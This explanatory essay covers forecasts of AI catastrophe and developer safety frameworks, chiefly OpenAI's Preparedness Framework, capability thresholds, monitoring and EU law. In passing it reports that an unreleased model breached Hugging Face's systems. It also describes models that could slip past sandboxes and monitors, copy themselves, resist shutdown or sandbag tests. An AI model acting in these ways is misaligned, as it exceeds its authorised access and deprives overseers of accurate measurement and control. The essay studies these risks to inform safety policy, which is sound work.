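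In 2026, two prominent safety researchers gave much higher figures than most of the tournament's participants. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his in a social media post, which Harford quotes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave his in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). AI systems now make such estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects probabilities from four leading AI models and publishes the median. The institute also surveys a panel of human experts, and reported their views on smaller disasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

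| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date given | About 50% |
| AIRO | An AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of all people | 2050 | 6% |
| Expert panel | An AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of all people | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

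The four AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 per cent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

Estimates differ partly because they cover different events. The expert panel's figure rises from 2 to 62 per cent when the question is about a smaller disaster. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which helps explain why this result sounds far more alarming than the 2022 tournament's.

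The form of the question can matter even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a Forecasting Research Institute test on members of the public. When college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of these answers must be far off, which shows that a quick survey provides little information about the risk. The result does not show that the estimates of experts and superforecasters are as unstable, because they had thought about the question for much longer.

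### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against using such figures to make policy. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do must give reasons those people can examine, and that a probability is not a reason unless something supports it. They look for that support in past cases, theory and the forecaster's skill. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to subjective probabilities in principle.

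Past cases help in estimating a probability if they resemble the new one. Car insurers may get estimates that differ by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they compare, but they can tolerate that. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, argues that even an apparently unique event, such as Greece leaving the euro, belongs to wider classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think extinction from AI has far less precedent than Tetlock's examples. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

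Theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to ruin world agriculture, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but this assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and even a correct answer would leave open whether people could control the AI.

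Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters can only guess without past cases or a theory. They found few quantitative models in the reasons that tournament participants wrote down. One suggestion was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI would look for resources in space and leave people alone. These possibilities are worth thinking about, but they give no basis for choosing an estimate of 3 per cent over 0.3 per cent.

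Forecasters with a good record can sometimes ask for trust without explaining their forecasts. But few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record on varied questions would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks.

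### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates

Narayanan and Kapoor support this last claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but never reports less than 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They estimate that F would need around a hundred million questions to have a 95 per cent chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, the squared error described earlier, F would need around a trillion.

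These figures depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Much of the difference between their scores then comes from luck on questions where they would have agreed. Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions, so this luck cancels out.

Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01, and the true probability *p*. On the same questions, the two scores differ only when *p* is below ε. With the logarithmic score, F gains about ε − *p* on G if the event does not happen and loses ln(ε/*p*) if it does. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is

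∫₀^ε [(1 − *p*)(ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*)] d*p* ≈ ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4,

or 0.000025 per question. The variance of this lead from one question to the next is also about ε²/4. For a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead, F's average lead has to be about 1.64 times its standard error, so the number of questions is about 1.64² × 4/ε², or 108,000. A similar calculation for the Brier score gives a lead of ε³/3, a variance of about ε⁴/3, and about 81,000 questions.

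| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figure | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, keeping the constants they dropped | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The figures for the same questions are slightly too low because they were calculated as if luck followed a bell curve. This approximation is inaccurate here because only about five of the events that separate F from G would happen in 108,000 questions. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 questions.

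No human forecaster will answer 140,000 questions, but an organiser could make the comparison with about 1,400 by asking only about events whose true probability is below 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent of the questions contribute nothing to it. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas if the forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 per cent. Detecting exaggeration of very small risks still takes many questions. If G's minimum were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the comparison would need about 14 million ordinary questions, or 14,000 about events with a true probability below 0.1 per cent.

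Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from results. AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions about rare events without tiring, although people would still have to find enough independent questions. The problem of the aliens remains. A forecaster who proves accurate about rare floods, bankruptcies and election upsets may still exaggerate the danger from AI, and nobody can check this directly, because human extinction can't be tested in 1,400 trials.

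Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scores reward exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. One of their own footnotes shows that this overstates the incentive, because the best report is the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should report about 0.5 per cent. That is close to the higher figure, but it is also the right probability to use when making decisions by expected value. Their worry about selection is more convincing. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and if they are wrong, no series of resolved questions has yet corrected them.

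### Replies to the argument

Defenders of forecasting answer that people use probabilities for other events that lack a clear reference class, and learn from how those probabilities change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Commentators published confident articles on both sides over the same period, and readers could follow the forecast more easily than they could combine the articles.

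Giving a numerical estimate also commits a person to how they will react to evidence. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1 per cent cannot consistently say that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe above one in 10,000, because their estimate today would then have to be higher than one in a million. If they feel that an attack should raise it far more than that, one of their numbers is wrong. This check is useful even if the estimate is inaccurate. But the Ukraine forecast only partly supports estimates of extinction, because it concerned a familiar kind of event, drew on daily news about troops, and had a deadline a year away.

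A reader of the essay raised a different difficulty, that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can justify "negligible" either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They reply in a footnote that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it does not show how large the danger is. They favour policies that help across a range of estimates, and the same reader pointed out that such policies should also work if the risk is high.

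Doubt about a model can raise a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that when an estimated probability is small, the chance of error in the assessment often matters more than the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst's model puts the risk at 1 per cent, but the analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if it is. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that the 10 per cent is a guess, but using the model's 1 per cent alone assumes that the model is sound.

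### Technology nobody has built

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and argues that there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people. In a video quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, she says that warnings of doom by 2030 assume machines will soon build machines smarter than humans. She argues that this idea is purely speculative because nobody can say exactly what operations it would take, and anyone who could would already have done it.

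Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replies that Hattiangadi's argument would also rule out concern about every other technology that nobody has built, because the only fact about AI it uses is that smarter-than-human systems do not exist yet. Economists' growth forecasts would have no rational basis either, since they rely on future inventions. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss atomic power, and the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

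Häggström is right that the argument fails, although his example benefits from hindsight. Rutherford's mistake shows that an unbuilt technology can deserve attention, but it does not show how often this happens. Szilard also had more than the idea of a bomb by 1939, because physicists had discovered that uranium atoms can split. People who fear superintelligence need comparable evidence about AI, so Häggström directs readers to technical research on whether AI could speed up its own development.

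The way developers make AI also weakens Hattiangadi's argument, which resembles Kay's about the wheel. People can describe a machine by what it does without knowing how it will do it. Developers train models instead of specifying their operations, so they often get abilities that they could not have programmed. In September 2026, an AI system solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, though nobody before that year could have listed the steps it would take. Not knowing the steps is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but not to ignore the possibility.

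### What the numbers communicate

Two people can give different figures because they disagree about what a figure should include. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes between inside-view norms, under which people report what their model of the future implies, and Knightian norms, under which they first adjust for anything the model might have missed. If someone following inside-view norms gives a 90 per cent chance of extinction, a listener with Knightian norms hears a claim to predict the future better than anyone can. The two then argue about whether such confidence is possible and never discuss the reasons for it. Ngo writes that his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, kept stalling for this reason. A commenter on the essay puts Yudkowsky's estimate of doom above 90 per cent.

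Ngo advises speakers to describe their model, for instance by saying that they see very few plausible paths to survival. One listener may turn that into a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another into 90 per cent, but both can ask about the paths. Speakers who do give a number should say how much it allows for unknown gaps in their model. Irving partly does this by saying that he is "not claiming precision" and that his 50 per cent reflects unresolved basic debates. Hubinger does not say in his short post how much his estimate allows for such gaps.

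Some commenters on Ngo's essay doubted that better wording would settle much. One thought that people often really disagree about how much to allow for the unknown. Another noted that admitting your model may be wrong makes you more hopeful only if you would be hopeful without the model. If the chance of error is 20 per cent and the fallback is 10 per cent, as before, an estimate of 90 per cent falls to 74 per cent, but with a fallback of 80 per cent it falls only to 88 per cent.

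Harford, an economist and journalist, asks what purpose the numbers serve. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations, as well as to make decisions, and even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The company needed to know whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, but the planners had not thought seriously about this.

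A single probability of doom has a similar defect, because a government choosing a policy can't learn from it how much the policy would change the risk. The risk could be 6 per cent whether a proposed rule would halve it or do nothing. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the baseline is also unclear. People can estimate the risk from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making products that work, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean.

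Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. They use the example to show that numbers do not prevent confusion, but it also supports giving numbers, because without hers nobody would have known how differently she and they used the word "optimistic".

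Differences between probability estimates matter because the stakes are large. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than 800 million deaths, so the expected toll is over 8 million at a probability of 1 per cent and over 80,000 at 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials who calculate expected deaths this way will adopt drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, because of an unfounded probability estimate.

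### How forecasts about AI have fared

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

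When the organisers included the other subjects, such as energy and weapons, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but a median cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised readers who wanted to trust any of the estimates to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, but the results so far favour the experts on questions about AI.

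Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who takes part in the institute's expert panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

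| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

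Todd had given the mathematical breakthrough only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. But like most forecasters, he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment. He also expects his forecast of how long a task AI agents can complete to hold up. He blames his errors partly on assuming that a recent speed-up might not last. He also misread percentage scores, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent matters as much as one from 10 to 20.

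AI systems have meanwhile become very good forecasters. Metaculus's regular FutureEval contest pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points on 99 questions, and a tie was within the margin of error. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the following season, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

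### From near questions to unprecedented ones

AIRO's forecasts rest on a record of short-term prediction. The institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its own benchmark in July 2026, and takes this as some basis for trusting AI forecasts of catastrophe. The result is a reasonable basis for trusting forecasts about the next few months, but no human or AI forecaster has a track record of predicting what the world will be like in 2050.

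In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of extinction and other disasters by 2100. The comparison used only 38 questions, so it could have missed a weak correlation, and more questions will resolve in 2030. For now, forecasters' track records cannot settle the dispute between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

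Accurate forecasts of AI progress may still matter indirectly. The institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5 per cent if it is rapid. Someone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should therefore have raised it as the results came in. But the results only revise expectations about the speed of progress. The panel's fivefold difference is a judgement about what would happen once very capable AI exists, which none of the scored questions has tested.

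Even good forecasters can do worse when the type of question changes. Scott Alexander, who defended subjective probabilities partly because forecasters' records are good, now treats AI progress as an anomaly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, matter most for policy. Researchers at the institute are now testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, because they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

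Politics may be even harder to predict than technical progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI built them on technical questions, often by taking steady trends seriously when the results sounded like science fiction, but that their predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on both technology and politics, since governments and companies will decide what to do with dangerous systems.

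Smaller disasters could help to close the gap. AIRO also forecasts cumulative harm from AI incidents, with thresholds far below a tenth of humanity, and Harford thinks people may learn something about larger losses from these smaller ones, which they can observe. The experts who gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 also gave an even chance that, if one happens, it will happen by 2035. Forecasters may have a real record of harm from AI within a decade or so.

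They would then have to extrapolate from disasters that kill dozens to one that kills hundreds of millions. titotal shows that such extrapolation can be very unreliable even with plentiful data. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the number of deaths per attack follows a clear fat-tailed curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. If the curve bends down very slightly beyond the largest attack on record, the probability is at least a thousand times smaller, and researchers cannot tell from data on ordinary attacks whether it does.

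## AI safety plans built on listed and measured risks

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model even though nobody can justify a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most leading developers divide the danger into specific risks they can test for. They list the worst harms they can think of, work out how an AI system might cause each one, and identify an ability the system would need to do so. They then set a capability threshold, a level of that ability at which they promise particular safeguards, and test whether new models have reached it.

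Suppose the harm is a long blackout caused by criminals. They might have to find an unknown flaw in a power company's software, break in, and take over the computers that control the grid. The developer can test on a simulated network whether a model can do these things. If the model can, the developer might train it to refuse risky requests, sell access only to customers it has vetted, and guard the model's weights against theft. The developer can do all of this without knowing the probability of a blackout.

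*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* describes how meat inspectors in the European Union similarly look for bacteria such as *Salmonella* and examine an animal further if they find signs of a risk. They can rely on these checks because doctors have long experience of what contaminated meat does to people. AI developers have no such experience linking test scores to deaths, so they have to argue for the link by explaining how the harm would happen.

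### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. The company rated each danger from low to critical. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing the model if any rating was still critical.

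OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore made "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five elements, and promised to keep looking for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the speaker explained that people who carefully test what is natural for them to check can still miss something important. As part of this work, the company held a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it offered up to ten top entries $25,000 in credits for using its models.

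OpenAI chose its categories in a way that gave some protection against gaps in the list. It wanted a minimal set of "tripwires", abilities that would have to appear before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Testing for such an ability can give warning of disasters that nobody has described, as long as they require it. For example, a developer that tests whether a model can break into well-defended networks does not need to predict whether attackers will target hospitals or banks. But the tests would give no warning of a disaster that required none of the listed abilities.

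The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, no longer includes the search for unknown-unknowns as an element. OpenAI now gives an ability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if the risk meets five criteria. One is that the risk is "Measurable", meaning OpenAI can find or design tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

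| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a path from AI to the harm | Harms nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Tests can measure an ability closely tied to the harm | Harms people can describe but not test for |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Smaller disasters, however frequent |
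| Net new | People could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, without advanced AI | Old dangers that AI makes slightly worse |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot stop it once it has begun | Slow harms that people could still correct |

Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one.

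To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. It runs automated tests first, and reaching a score set in advance suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

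### Was OpenAI right to change it?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version has "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". There are good reasons for this focus. When a company promises to test for a named ability, outsiders can ask which test it used and how the model scored, whereas almost any amount of looking would keep a promise to look for unknown dangers. OpenAI also could not have attached safeguards to a danger nobody had named.

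OpenAI also lists dangers that do not meet the criteria. It calls them Research Categories, and promises to study how the harm might happen and to develop better tests. The 2025 list includes models that can carry out long attacks without human direction, copy themselves and resist shutdown, or undermine their safeguards. It also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that would-be bomb makers face physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material.

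The measurability criterion is harder to defend as a way of deciding which dangers deserve a threshold, because how easily a developer can test for a danger has little to do with how bad it would be. Governments already guard nuclear material, so OpenAI may lose little by tracking that danger less closely, but the criterion would also exclude an untestable danger that nobody guards against. Another Research Category is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on tests than it would in real use, which could make every other measurement misleading. OpenAI's answer is to find tests that overcome the problem, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

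OpenAI's reasons for the criteria also do not explain why it dropped the search. The company could have tracked only measurable risks and still paid a few people to look for new ones, since that work would not need thresholds. A standing team might catch an effect like emergent misalignment early. But apart from the contest, there is little public evidence of what the search produced, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI lost by ending it.

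Another complaint is that the promises are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for the risk that may remain, so two people could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the company had kept its promise.

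### Acting without a probability

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In 2023, OpenAI had set the bar for finding flaws higher, at "all software projects".

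OpenAI gave no probability that Astra had this ability. It introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

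OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states the rule more generally. The company had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer takes precautions until it has good evidence that a model is not dangerous.

Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to bring out its abilities, so no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability. In practice, staff must decide how unlikely the ability has to be before they stop worrying about it, which is a judgement about probability even if nobody states a number.

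Rough odds may still be enough, as with the raid on bin Laden's compound. Suppose precautions cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth taking at any probability above 1 per cent, so an adviser who says 5 per cent and another who says 80 should both recommend them. If the precautions cost $2 billion, the break-even probability rises to 40 per cent and the advisers would disagree. Being unable to rule out the ability is therefore a good reason to take cheap precautions, but deciding on expensive ones requires a better estimate of its probability.

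Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to tests of dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring them, but it added them because it could not rule this out. OpenAI later took the same approach with Astra. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. OpenAI noted that its reports on abilities and safeguards resembled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly inspired its five criteria.

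### A listed danger that still caused harm

Thresholds did not prevent a serious incident with a model other than Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model in the breach did not have that rating.

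OpenAI had considered this danger. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model might get around sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers run models) and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools.

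OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The monitors look for harmful behaviour as it happens, including data theft and unauthorised access, so they may catch a model whose abilities the tests underestimated. However, they still depend on someone having described what harmful behaviour looks like.

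OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of sandboxes, alignment tests, safeguards and monitoring that runs from training to release. The company does not seem to have published a third version of the framework yet.

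### Foreseeable harm in law

Lawmakers also have to decide which dangers developers must plan for, and they often limit these to foreseeable ones. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or policing, must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* explains that they must also estimate how likely these risks are, both when people use the system as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might have to consider that managers could use it to choose whom to dismiss.

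Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen, not just what the developer did foresee. A developer therefore cannot escape responsibility merely by failing to think of a danger that others in its field would have recognised. The test does not require it to plan for dangers that nobody could reasonably have thought of. A danger can be foreseeable even if its probability is unknown, so the law can cover many cases of ambiguity but few of true unawareness.

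Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, and can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Every signatory to the Code must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Code also calls for a structured search for other risks, similar to the one OpenAI dropped from its own framework in 2025.

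OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document covered specific legal duties. The two documents list different risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, partly because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It put the risk back, as manipulation, in the Frontier Governance Framework, but called its methods for assessing it exploratory and thought monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

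Under the Code, a danger can therefore stay on a developer's list even when the developer cannot measure it well. It is less clear that the duty to look for other risks has had much effect. OpenAI mentions structured processes for identifying risks, but it covers only the four categories named in the Code.

The legal document also includes much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, in which severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines the risks covered by the legal document as "foreseeable and material", and includes any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This closely follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The single-incident condition is a significant limit, because ten thousand separate frauds of $100,000 each would not count, even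 though they would cost $1 billion in total.

A foreseeability test can also discourage developers from searching hard for unusual dangers, because a developer that does so will find it more difficult to claim later that it could not have foreseen them. The Code of Practice partly corrects this by requiring signatories to look for further risks, so a signatory that does not look has already broken its commitment.

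### Numerical models of misuse

OpenAI wrote that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But its published risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and don't include probabilities. To estimate the expected loss from an ability, an analyst also needs assumptions about the people who might use it.

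A simple model of misuse multiplies three quantities:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups a year try to extort money from hospitals by locking their computers. If 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $4 million, the expected loss is $20 million. Tests then suggest that help from a new AI model would raise the success rate to 8 per cent. With the same number of attempts, the expected loss rises to $32 million. If the easier method also attracts new criminals and attempts triple, it rises to $96 million.

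The developer can learn something about the success rate from its tests, but very little about the number of attempts, which depends on how much money criminals expect to make and how much they fear arrest. Police records and insurance claims can help with ordinary extortion, but there is hardly any record of attempts or successes for biological attacks that kill thousands of people. Errors also multiply when an analyst breaks an attack into steps. If there are five steps and the estimate for each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the final estimate could be off by a factor of up to 32.

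Experiments can reduce this uncertainty for individual steps. In a 2024 exercise at the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to their ability to plan one. *Dark Speculation* points out that the exercise doesn't show whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to cause great harm with language models. The exercise also tested only the models available at the time.

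Even a rough risk model can show where people disagree. If one analyst expects a loss of $32 million from hospital extortion and another expects $96 million, they may agree about what the AI system can do and differ only in their assumptions about criminals. In that case, they would learn more by studying criminals than by testing the AI system again.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

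An analyst can build a misuse model only for a disaster that somebody has described. In *Dark Speculation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to describe more of them. One group writes a detailed story about a disaster that has never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result, and commissions another story.

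Their precedent comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. A government programme asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The instructions gave the bomb's size and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate the cost of damaged property, lost business and injured workers. Because the scenario was so specific, each insurer could check which of its customers were in the affected area.

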